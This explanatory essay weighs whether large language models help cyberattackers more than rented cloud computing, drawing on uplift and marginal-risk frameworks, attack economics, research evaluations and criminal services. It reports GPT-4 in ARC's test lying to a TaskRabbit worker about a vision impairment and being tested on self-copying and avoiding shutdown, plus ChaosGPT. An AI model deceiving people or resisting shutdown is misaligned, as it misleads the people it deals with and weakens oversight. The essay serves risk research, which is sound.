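# Do large language models help malicious actors more than cloud computing already does?

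## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text. Developers train them on large collections of writing and program code. The same model can draft a letter, write software, explain a flaw in somebody else's software, or keep up a conversation with a stranger. Cloud computing is older and simpler. A company fills warehouses with computers and rents them out over the internet by the hour or the second. Nearly anyone with a payment card can use either one, including attackers, who use computers to steal, defraud, spy or disrupt. Attackers could rent thousands of machines before language models existed, and how much the models add to that is disputed.

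### Cloud accounts, models and agents

A cloud account lets a customer choose the type and number of computers to rent and, within minutes, run the same program on all of them. Running many copies at once (parallelism) is cheap. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses a price of $1.80 an hour for one of the specialised processors on which developers train AI, so renting a thousand of them for an hour would cost $1,800. But the customer has to supply the program, and running a bad program on more computers does not improve it.

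Ian Ahl of the security firm Permiso told Krebs on Security (2024) that criminals who got hold of a working cloud account traditionally used it to mine cryptocurrency or send spam. By 2024, many of them wanted to use the language models that Amazon sells through its Bedrock service. Because a cloud account can now include a language model, comparing the two only makes sense if "cloud account" means the machines alone.

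A language model gives its user text tailored to their situation, though some of it will be wrong. The user describes a goal in ordinary words and gets back a plan, a piece of code, an email to a named person, or an explanation of why the last attempt failed.

An agent can connect a language model to cloud computing. The software around the model, called its scaffold, sends the model a goal and a list of permitted commands, runs whichever command the model returns, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. If the permitted commands include the use of a cloud account, the agent can start machines by itself. This is now common enough to cause billing problems. InfoQ (2026) quoted one practitioner as saying "we are all handing agents cloud credentials right now", along with advice to block expensive types of machine before running an agent.

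### GPT-4, Auto-GPT and ChaosGPT

Public argument over this combination grew quickly in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and its *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks, describes a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group. ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether such a program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for calling a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself more robust. The tasks included phishing a particular person (tricking them by message into giving up a password), installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through the errand site TaskRabbit.

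Some parts of the program worked. When a TaskRabbit worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle for it. But ARC found the program as a whole ineffective at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. This result is preliminary because ARC had only earlier versions of GPT-4 and could not train them further for the tasks. Still, the program had its cloud server from the start, and OpenAI listed the model's short working memory and its problem-solving among the limiting factors.

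On 30 March a developer in Edinburgh, Toran Bruce Richards, released a similar loop online for anyone to use. According to Fortune (2023), his Auto-GPT connected GPT-4 to a tool for chaining prompts together and a database that served as memory. Within days someone had named a copy ChaosGPT and given it the goal of destroying humanity. An alarmed post from the time, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, described it as "too stupid to get very far" but predicted that every better model would improve it. Daniel Jeffries of the AI Infrastructure Alliance told VentureBeat that Auto-GPT's reasoning failed 15 to 30% of the time. If each step failed at that rate and no step could be repaired, a ten-step job would succeed 3 to 20% of the time.

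In 2023, it was fair to say that a program as unreliable as GPT-4, which anyone could run in many copies, offered much the same as a cloud account. Later models have long since overtaken GPT-4. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that AI agents were now hacking "at computer speeds and scale". One of his examples was an agent from XBOW that reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a site for reporting software flaws, after reporting more than 1,000 new flaws in a few months.

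### The two positions

In its strongest form, the cloud argument holds that anyone can already run many copies of a program in parallel at low cost. Attackers have done this heavily for years, so systems on the internet already face constant automated attacks, and any system that survives online can withstand them. On this view, running many copies of a mediocre program is nothing new, and a language model in a loop is another mediocre program that runs more slowly than most.

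Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, is the closest to a named proponent, but his *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) is about automation in general, not cloud computing in particular. Automated attacks have a long history. In 1988 the Morris worm infected a tenth of the internet in under a day, and in 2003 SQL Slammer doubled its number of victims every 8.5 seconds. The Emotet network, which had infected 1.6 million systems by its takedown in 2021, searched its victims' inboxes for unanswered messages and replied to them in the victims' names. Hutchins estimates that an empty web server put online today would probably draw hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. Attackers can also buy the skills they lack from criminals who sell malware, phishing, stolen network access and developers' work as services. He thinks these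 are mostly cheaper and better than anything an attacker would build with AI.

Hutchins acknowledges that some attacks are only partly automated. In espionage by states and in ransomware attacks on chosen companies, a program often makes the first break-in, but human operators then do most of the work of moving through the network and gaining control of it. These attacks usually hurt their victims most. Hutchins believes that a simple script could do most of this work too, and that attackers have not written one because they succeed often enough by hand. His view deserves weight because he spent over a decade studying attackers' own systems, but he offers it as a belief. If he is wrong about the script, a model could help attackers most with the work that humans now do by hand.

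The opposing argument is that rented computers can run many copies of a program, but someone still has to write it, aim it at a particular victim and change it when it fails. Those tasks used to require a skilled person, and a well-prompted model can now do at least some of them. Schneier made this case in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). In 1998, when members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, doing damage took skill. The number of possible attackers grew when "script kiddies", who understood little, began running tools that others had written. Schneier thinks AI is widening this gap between skill and ability faster than before, because current models can carry out attacks with "only minimal prompting", although they do better when skilled people use them. He adds that the years it takes to become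 a doctor or an engineer also instil a moral code, which people miss if they get the ability without the training.

Two readers made points close to the cloud argument in comments on the essay. One objected that the problem is scale, not skill, since a compromised machine can join an attacking network no matter who wrote the code. The other argued that ten billion script kiddies are no worse than one if the same defence stops them all. This is a good argument if every attacker runs the same tool, but a weaker one if each copy can examine what blocked it and try something different.

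The history Schneier describes supports both sides. Script kiddies had ability without skill decades before language models, so packaged skill was already for sale. The cloud argument is harder to apply to work that nobody could package. Swindlers who spend weeks gaining a victim's trust by message before taking the money have to keep up each conversation, and renting more computers never helped them much with that. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) raises the prospect of models holding many such conversations in parallel. Swindlers could then use the cloud's old advantage for a job that had always needed a person's attention.

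### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Both sides are making claims about uplift, which is how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than without it. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers who study human performance use the word for any measurable improvement from access to AI, while safety researchers mean improvements that create or amplify a risk. The guidelines recommend specifying the system, the outcome, the group of people and the alternative the system is compared with.

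Uplift can also be expressed as a number. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the expected chance at baseline. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success from 2% to 4%, the efficacy uplift is 2.

How much a model helps an attacker depends on the baseline, which is what the attacker is assumed to have already. In a test described in the GPT-4 system card, experts put questions about unconventional weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 shortened the research by several hours with no loss of accuracy. The information was already public, so GPT-4 added nothing to what a determined person could eventually find, but it added a great deal for someone with a search engine and only one evening. OpenAI expected the information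 to be most useful to people without scientific training, so the answer would probably be different again for a trained specialist.

The same thing happens with computer attacks. Compared with a bare cloud account, almost any working attack tool gives large uplift, including free ones that are older than language models. The cloud argument is therefore weakest when taken literally. It becomes serious once the baseline also includes web search, free hacking tools and criminal services for hire, because the model then gives uplift only if it helps attackers more than all of those do. Some AI developers use a similar baseline in their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one threshold that counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools".

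Marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds beyond what the baseline already makes possible. Kapoor and colleagues brought the term into the debate over open models, whose files anyone can download, and defined it as the extent to which such models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. It differs from uplift in taking account of defences. If a model doubled a spammer's output and the mail filters caught all of it, the spammer would have uplift and society would have almost no marginal risk. Their framework has six steps, which they worked through for the automated search for software flaws:

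| Step | The case of automated flaw-finding, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use tools that find flaws automatically |
| Existing risk, without open models | Attackers need only one flaw, and have long had fuzzers (programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks) and Metasploit, a free kit for testing break-ins |
| Existing defences | Defenders stack several layers of protection, run the same tools first, and pay outsiders for reporting flaws |
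| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding at this with open models |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use models too, and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep access to the best tools and invest in using them; better models do not upset the balance between attack and defence |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they found a considerable marginal risk for faked sexual images of real people. Part of the reason was that open models made such images, which had been possible with Photoshop for years, much easier for people with no expertise to create. Documented harm followed.

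The low rating for flaw-finding dates from February 2024, and the last row of the table is the part most likely to change. The framework has lasted better than the rating. When its creators applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools. Without that comparison, evidence that a model can do something dangerous does not answer the cloud argument.

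### Three questions in place of one

Joshua Saxe, in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, argues that attackers pick the easiest route to what they want, and that most of them already get there with simple phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws. He would rather ask which groups of attackers a new model would unblock, and what they would do then. Following that advice, the question of whether models help attackers more than cloud computing does comes apart into three:

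- Do more people become able to attack?
- Do existing attackers do more, or do it faster?
- Do the best attackers gain abilities they lacked?

Whether language models increase the number of attackers and whether they help experienced attackers may well have different answers. If a model lets novices run a fraud that professionals have run for years, there are more attackers, but the professionals have learned nothing new.

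Schneier's argument is mainly about how many people can attack. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a similar point. Its summary in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions ready-made AI tools on underground markets that "lower the skill threshold for attacks".

The cloud argument is strongest against claims about volume and speed, because attackers could already buy both, but it has never fully answered even those claims. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) looked at skilled and unskilled attackers separately and judged that both could benefit from more convincing phishing messages and from faster, larger-scale gathering of public information about targets. At the time, models did not appear to be better than existing tools at finding flaws.

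Measuring uplift as a ratio can mislead when the attackers are already highly capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and similarly equipped groups may get less relative uplift with biological weapons because they start from a high baseline, but that a modest improvement may matter more in their hands because they have the specialists and equipment to use it. In an invented example of a computer attack, a novice's chance of success rises from 1% to 3%, an uplift of 3, while a state hacking unit's chance rises from 60% to 75%, an uplift of only 1.25. Over a hundred attempts each, the novice gets two more successes and the unit gets fifteen, probably against far better defended targets.

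## Theory: what parallel computing supplies and what it leaves scarce

### An attack as a chain of steps

An attack on a computer system usually takes several steps, and the attacker has to complete them all. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of seven steps from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares a malicious program, delivers it, uses a flaw to run it, installs it so that it stays, keeps a connection open to it, and finally does what the attack was for, such as copying files. Each step takes time or money, and each can fail.

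As with Auto-GPT's ten-step job, the chances of the steps multiply, and each one assumes that the step before it worked. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* contains estimates for a ransomware gang that breaks into a small or medium-sized company without help from AI:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Getting in through a flaw in a public website | 60% |
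| Running malicious code | 50% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Moving to other machines on the network | 65% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% |
| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% |

These six figures multiply to about 3.3%. If a better tool made the break-in certain, the total would rise only to 5.5%. Even a gang that never failed at the first five steps would get paid just 30% of the time, because most victims refuse.

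A cloud account lets an attacker make more attempts, which helps if the attempts fail for different reasons. Suppose a step works one time in ten. If each failure is bad luck, such as a wrong password guess, twenty attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 88%. But if the attacker's program works on only one system in ten, and the target isn't one of them, all twenty copies will fail for the same reason.

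Extra machines also don't shorten the work that people do. If an attack takes ten hours and a fixed program can do six of them, unlimited machines still leave four hours of human work, so the attacker can attack at most two and a half times as often. To go faster, the attacker has to hire people, buy the remaining steps from other criminals, or find a program that can do them.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

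*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) sorts attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, attacking twice as many people costs less than twice as much, or C(2N) < 2C(N). Spam is the usual example. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's talk, sending ten million phishing emails costs almost nothing more than sending five million. In a non-scalable attack, somebody has to work on each victim, so attacking twice as many costs twice as much.

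The reward in both cases is N × Y × V, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the yield (the share of them who fall for it), and V is the average amount the attacker gets from each of those who do. One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Herley assumed it broke even, which puts its cost at $2,800 too. For the same money, an attacker who spent an hour on each person at the minimum wage could reach 386 people, so the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

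Personal attention does improve the yield, but not by nearly enough. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalised ones fooled 72%, which is 4.5 times better. To match the spammer, the targeted attacker has to make up the whole difference in reach with a higher yield, richer victims, or both:

(Y targeted ÷ Y spam) × (V targeted ÷ V spam) ≥ (N spam ÷ N targeted)

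If the spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people, and each of the targeted attacker's victims is worth 1,000 times as much, the targeted attacker's yield must still be ten times higher to match the spammer's return. Targeted attackers therefore look for the few people who are worth far more than average, and need some way to recognise them from outside. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that, among everyone else, "most users never experience most attacks", even if they neglect basic precautions.

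Finding the right victims is also expensive. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and that the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. The attacker would then have to find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among other people. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

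In Herley's terms, the cloud argument is right about scalable attacks, which already cost very little, but has little bearing on the rest. His theory also fits the otherwise puzzling fact that so many careless people come to no harm. But he had no attackers' accounts to work from, and the break-even assumption and the hour at minimum wage are only illustrations. The theory also covers only attackers who want money, not, for example, a spy who wants one ministry's files and has no reason to compare yields.

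### Models as cheap work on each victim

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from the same division, which they call breadth and depth. An attacker could go broad or go deep, but almost never both. They describe the value of an attack with a simple equation:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the attack

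Much of that last cost is the same whether the software has a thousand users or a million. Attackers therefore study popular software and treat all their victims alike, typically by encrypting everyone's files and demanding money. Carlini and colleagues argue that a language model can both study the software and tailor the attack to each victim. Obscure software would then be worth attacking, and the attacker could look for whatever each victim would pay most to protect.

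They tested parts of this idea. In one test, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to steal passwords from five kinds of web server software, written in four programming languages. Each handles logins differently, so a single script for all five would be hard to write. Given the same prompt each time, Claude found the login code in all five and changed it to send the passwords to the experimenters. It also restarted four of the five servers correctly. Running more copies of a script written for one server would not have worked on the other four.

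A second set of tests used half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool searched them for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, though nearly a third of its hits were wrong. A language model found over 600, and fewer than 5% of its hits were wrong, but it cost $60 to $100. The model's advantage grew when the researchers translated a sample of the emails. The conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English total, while the model's count changed by no more than 6%.

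Claude 3.5 Sonnet also read each employee's emails as a whole and correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. No search for fixed patterns could have found that. But a blackmailer would have had to spend several thousand dollars running the model on all the emails to get this one lead.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that several of their attacks were not yet profitable. They spent $270 having Claude 3.7 Sonnet examine 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. It reported flaws in 54, of which 19 were real and three were serious. Each serious flaw therefore cost $90 to find, not counting the work of checking the reports, and an attacker would have to recover that money from fewer than 1,000 users.

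In the spam campaign Herley describes, each email earned less than a thousandth of a cent, so personalisation that raised the yield 4.5 times would lose money if it cost more than two to three thousandths of a cent per email. At the prices Carlini and colleagues paid, a cheap model cost at least four times that just to read one email. On those figures, a model could not have paid for itself in bulk spam, although it might in frauds that earn more from each victim. Carlini and colleagues expect prices to keep falling, and point out that GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

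Their argument also assumes that a model's mistakes do the attacker little harm. They reason that if a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only a tenth of the value. Their own test of browser extensions suggests that the loss is larger, because 35 of the 54 reports were false and the researchers had to check all 54 by hand. A failed attempt can also alert the defender.

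They have in mind capable criminal groups that already run ransomware or large phishing campaigns. They therefore argue mainly about existing attackers doing more, and say little about whether novices could start. They also assumed that models were worse than experts at finding flaws, and so would not help much against the best-defended targets. That assumption was reasonable in early 2025 but is now out of date. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Anthropic's report that large technology companies using its Mythos model found previously unknown flaws at five to ten times their earlier rate. They found more than 10,000 within a month of the model's release. These companies were defenders, but the same skill would be valuable to an attacker.

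If Carlini and colleagues are right, small organisations have the most to fear. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes organisations that spend little on security because they assume attackers have no good reason to target them. Herley's theory explains why this was often sensible. Once attackers can target each victim with little effort, low spending becomes riskier, even if the organisation's own systems stay the same.

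### A worked example

Invented numbers make the comparison with cloud computing easier to see. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 targets, and each success pays $1,000. The attacker can run the same script on all of them, pay a skilled person to work on each one as well, or add a language model instead:

| Method | Cost per target | Success rate | Successes | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
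| Uniform script | $0.01 | 0.1% | 10 | $100 | $9,900 |
| Script plus skilled labour | $30.01 | 1% | 100 | $300,100 | −$200,100 |
| Script plus model | $2.01 | 0.5% | 50 | $20,100 | $29,900 |

The skilled person succeeds twice as often as the model, but the attacker still loses about $200,000 by using one. With the model, the attacker earns $20,000 more than with the script, and this is the model's gain beyond what a cloud account already offers. That gain disappears if the model's success rate falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, because the attacker then gets 30 successes and makes $9,900, about the same as with the script.

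Extra work on a target pays if the increase in the chance of success times the value of a success exceeds the cost of the work. Here, skilled labour adds 0.9 percentage points for $30, so it pays only where a success is worth more than $3,333. The model adds 0.4 points for $2, so it pays wherever a success is worth more than $500. Attackers used to have reason to use only the script on victims worth between $500 and $3,333, but now it pays to use the model on them as well.

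The result also depends on whether the attacker is short of money or targets. Each dollar spent on the script alone brings in $100, while each dollar spent on the script and model together brings in about $2.50. An attacker with only $100 should therefore use the script alone. So should an attacker with little money and an endless supply of similar targets, because running the script on 30,000 targets would cost only $300 and earn about as much as running the model on 10,000. The model becomes worth its price when the attacker has money left but no new targets.

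There is some evidence that criminals run out of targets. In Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium*, a member of the expert panel says that when an easy new way into companies appears, ransomware gangs scan the internet for vulnerable organisations, attacks spike, and within a couple of weeks the gangs have "used up" the victims. More machines would only help them reach that point sooner, so a program that could get into some of the remaining companies would be worth more to them.

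### Google DeepMind's costs and bottlenecks

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked which steps in real attacks a model might make easier or cheaper. They argue that the main danger is a model suddenly making it much easier to carry out steps that used to be slow, expensive or impossible for less skilled attackers. Finding a previously unknown flaw, for example, can take experts months.

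They began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in attacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had collected from more than 20 countries. Using these and other records of attacks, they chose seven typical kinds of attack chain:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a system until it stops working
- interception of messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website
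- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page that other people open
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that defenders do not know about

For each step in an attack chain, they considered how much time, labour and specialised knowledge it needs, and how hard it is to repeat against many targets. A step where attackers struggle is a bottleneck. Cloud computing mostly makes steps easier to repeat, while a language model might also reduce the labour and knowledge required.

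The team then worked with outside partners to write 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks, each a capture-the-flag task in which the model had to find a hidden string. Gemini 2.0 Flash could run up to 30 commands per attempt and solved 12 of the 50. It solved both trivial challenges, six of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The team concluded that AI was giving attackers more speed and scale but was not yet changing what they could do. This evidence fit the cloud argument quite well in early 2025, but Gemini 2.0 Flash is now far behind the best models, so its score is weak evidence of what attackers can do today.

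It is harder to tell whether the method measures what it is meant to measure. Rodriguez and colleagues planned to add up the savings across all seven chains, as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. They also planned to compare the model with a person or a conventional tool at each step. But the results for Gemini are success rates, which do not show how many hours or dollars an attacker would save. The 12,000 records are similarly limited because they show what attackers asked of AI, not what they gained from it.

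The method also assumes that making a bottleneck easier to overcome leads to more attacks or worse ones. Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* praises the amount of data but criticizes the framework for leaving out money laundering and not considering how attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

### Nine risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the research organisation SaferAI, goes a step further and estimates harm in dollars. It covers nine scenarios, from an amateur sending phishing emails to a state stealing weapons designs. In each one, the expected harm per year is the product of four factors:

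number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, mostly from data two or three years old. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem. The problems came from Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies have paid people to report.

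The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated again. Each scenario required 50 estimates per person, so the experts did only one, the ransomware attack on a smaller company. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked the answers for anything implausible.

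In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm. The increase was largest for the amateur phisher, but otherwise it had no clear relation to the attacker's skill. AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies with ransomware but had little effect on the number attacking large ones. This is roughly what one would expect if Carlini and colleagues are right about neglected targets.

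Estimated harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' responses suggested that AI tools might mislead or slow down already skilled attackers. Part of the fall was an artifact of the method, because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

No single factor explained the uplift across all nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker, which extra machines increase most directly, was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts predicted that attackers would hold back for fear of detection or would lack the infrastructure for many more attacks. If those predictions are right, a model that only helped the same people attack more often would add little. However, the predictions are guesses, and no one counted actual attacks to check them.

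In the one scenario that both groups estimated, the results depended heavily on who made the estimates. The human and simulated experts nearly agreed about the chance of success at each step, differing by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the figures together compounded these differences, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times higher. The simulated experts' estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low. The nine human experts may instead have been too pessimistic, and there is no measured figure to check either group against.

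The team recommends against using the exact numbers for decisions, and acknowledges that no objective data connect a test score to any of the four factors. The models treat every step as a complete success or failure, although steps in real attacks often succeed only partly. They also assume that attackers can use the AI without restrictions and that defenders do not react, and both assumptions raise the estimates. The chance of being paid is especially uncertain. Several experts could not say whether an AI that is good at programming would be any good at negotiating a ransom.

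### Limits other than skill and computing

The discussion so far has considered two things attackers might lack, machines and skill. Perhaps they have enough of both and are limited instead by the difficulty of making money from a break-in, the fear of arrest, or defenders' responses. If so, neither a cloud account nor a language model would make much difference.

The argument about money is strongest for theft from bank accounts. As Herley explains in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore need "mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers begin to bounce. Stealing passwords is easy by comparison, and stolen passwords reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the account's balance.

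A language model does not remove this obstacle. In another test by Carlini and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet navigated a bank's website and filled in the forms for a $500 transfer, using $3 worth of computing. But the bank asks customers to confirm any transfer to a new recipient, and a real thief would also have needed a money mule.

In the worked example, if the attacker has only enough money mules for ten successes, the model adds cost but no income, because the script already produces ten. Each additional success the attacker can cash out brings in $1,000 and costs about $500 in model use, so the full gain of $20,000 requires enough mules for 50 successes. A model that picked out richer victims would still help an attacker with few mules, because each mule could then move more money.

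Extortion is different because victims of ransomware usually pay in cryptocurrency, which Golden Gate Institute does not consider a bottleneck. Gangs are limited instead by whether victims pay, and how much. Some of the human experts who estimated the ransomware scenario pointed out that companies often have a fixed policy on paying, and that gangs already base their demands on what a company can afford. Others thought a model could find more damaging files to threaten the victim with, as Carlini and colleagues also expect.

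Some of the same experts thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation was not technical. The LockBit gang asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and newcomers also need a reputation, because victims have to believe their threats. A novice with an excellent model would still lack both. Other experts replied that newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware code, particularly in countries with weak policing.

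Fear of arrest and retaliation seems to restrain some attackers. The Golden Gate Institute mentions a ransomware gang that apologised after one of its partners attacked a children's hospital. States hold back too, partly because their own systems are vulnerable. But if models make attacks possible for people with less to lose, the fears of today's gangs are a poor guide to how the newcomers will behave.

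Defenders' reactions especially limit high-volume attacks. Each extra email to a company raises the chance that an employee reports it and the company blocks the rest. In the worked example, defenders need to stop only two in five of the model's successes to erase its advantage over the script. Renting more machines has the same drawback, probably to a greater degree, because identical attacks are easier to recognise. A more convincing or harder-to-detect attack can succeed more often without any increase in volume.

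Defenders also tend to react slowly, because they have to test a new version of their software before they install it everywhere, whereas an attacker can try something and abandon it if it fails. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit more in the near term, because AI shortens important stages of an attack and makes sophisticated attacks easier. It also finds that there is no widely accepted way to measure these abilities.

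Golden Gate Institute combines these limits into a rule. An advance in AI will significantly increase the number of attacks if it helps with every step that is holding attackers back, more attacks would not provoke a strong reaction, and it does not help defenders just as much. The rule assumes that attacks have already risen as far as some limit allows. That is plausible, but the institute relies on judgement to identify that limit for each kind of attack.

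Its analysis of denial-of-service attacks shows how the answer can differ even within one type of crime. The simpler kind floods a website with meaningless traffic from infected machines. Attackers are limited by how many machines they can infect and how many profitable victims lack protection, and the institute expects AI to make only a marginal difference. The other kind imitates real visitors, for instance by filling in forms, to overload the website's databases. It is harder to block, but it needs a different script for every website. Writing those scripts used to be too much work for attacks on many small sites, and the institute thinks a model could write them.

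## The computing attackers already had, and how they obtain models

### Botnets

Floods of meaningless traffic usually come from a botnet, a group of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. Many botnets have contained more than a million machines, and some more than ten million. No cloud company could match the price, because the machines' owners paid for the hardware and electricity.

A botnet's computing power was less impressive. If ten million home computers can each do 3 billion operations a second, and the operator uses only a tenth of that so the owners don't notice, together they do 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Smominru, a botnet that mined cryptocurrency, probably managed about 3 × 10¹⁶, judging by how fast it mined. A single H100, an Nvidia AI chip, does around 10¹⁵, although at lower precision. These estimates are rough, but by operations per second, the ten million home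 computers equalled about three H100s, and Smominru about thirty.

A botnet is also poorly suited to running a large language model, because the chips that share a large model have to exchange data constantly and home internet connections are slow. A model spread across home computers might use the hardware a thousand times less efficiently than one in a data centre, and take a second or more to produce each word.

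Operators mostly used botnets to flood websites, send spam and mine cryptocurrency. A hijacked computer can do its share of these jobs without any information about the victim, and it hardly matters if a few thousand others fail. Often the machine's internet connection is worth more than its processor. In July 2026 Krebs on Security described cheap television streaming boxes that secretly rent out their owners' connections to strangers and also pose as mobile phones to click on advertisements. Chinese and Russian hackers similarly rent cloud servers in the United States partly to get an American internet address, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*, and the National Security Agency is not allowed to monitor American networks.

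This evidence supports the cloud argument on volume. But attackers had millions of machines for many years and mostly used them for jobs that needed no judgement. Emotet's automatic replies to its victims' emails came closer to a tailored attack, but they still followed a fixed procedure. Even if Hutchins is right that criminals didn't need to automate anything harder, they might still use a program that could do it.

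### Skill for hire

Attackers who lacked technical skill could buy services that made up for some of it. Webstresser, a website that sold denial-of-service attacks, had over 136,000 registered users when police closed it in 2018. Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted 4 million attacks and reported prices from €15 a month. LabHost, a similar service for phishing, had about 10,000 users, who paid an average of $249 a month for ready-made copies of real companies' websites and a tool for managing the theft as it happened. When police shut it down in 2024, Europol had linked at least 40,000 web addresses to it.

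Ransomware gangs work like franchises. LockBit's developers wrote the software and ran the website where victims paid, while partners broke into the victims' networks and usually kept 80% of each ransom. According to the US Justice Department, LockBit attacked more than 2,500 victims and collected at least $500 million in ransoms.

These services are the strongest baseline for judging how much a model helps attackers. A LabHost customer already had a convincing fake bank website and didn't need to program, so a model that could build another one would have added little. To help this customer, a model would have to do something the kit did not, such as choosing richer victims or persuading suspicious ones.

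But buying the tools did not guarantee success. When Britain's National Crime Agency seized LockBit's records in 2024, it identified 194 partners. Of these, 75 never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. So 114 partners (59%) had professional ransomware and seem to have earned nothing from it. Some of them probably couldn't break into a worthwhile company, which a model might help with. Others may have met victims who refused to pay anyone, and a model would help them less, but the records do not separate the two groups.

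Criminal sellers have since added language models to their range. *Malla* (2024) examined 212 services on underground marketplaces that had repurposed existing models for malicious use. This complicates the comparison because criminal services for hire may now include AI. If one group of attackers in a 2026 test gets a model and the other can buy whatever criminals sell, both groups may be using models. A fair test of what models add has to exclude them from the baseline.

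### Stolen and resold access

Attackers also steal access to models. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. The thief takes over a company's cloud account or steals the secret key its software uses to call a model, and the company gets the bill.

In 2024 the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked one of its own access keys to see what would happen. Krebs on Security reported that someone was using it within minutes. Over two days the intruders made more than 75,000 successful calls to a model and ran up most of a $3,500 bill. Nearly all the calls came from a service selling sexual role-play, and there was no sign that anyone used the key to plan break-ins. Another firm, Sysdig, estimated that year that an undetected theft could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

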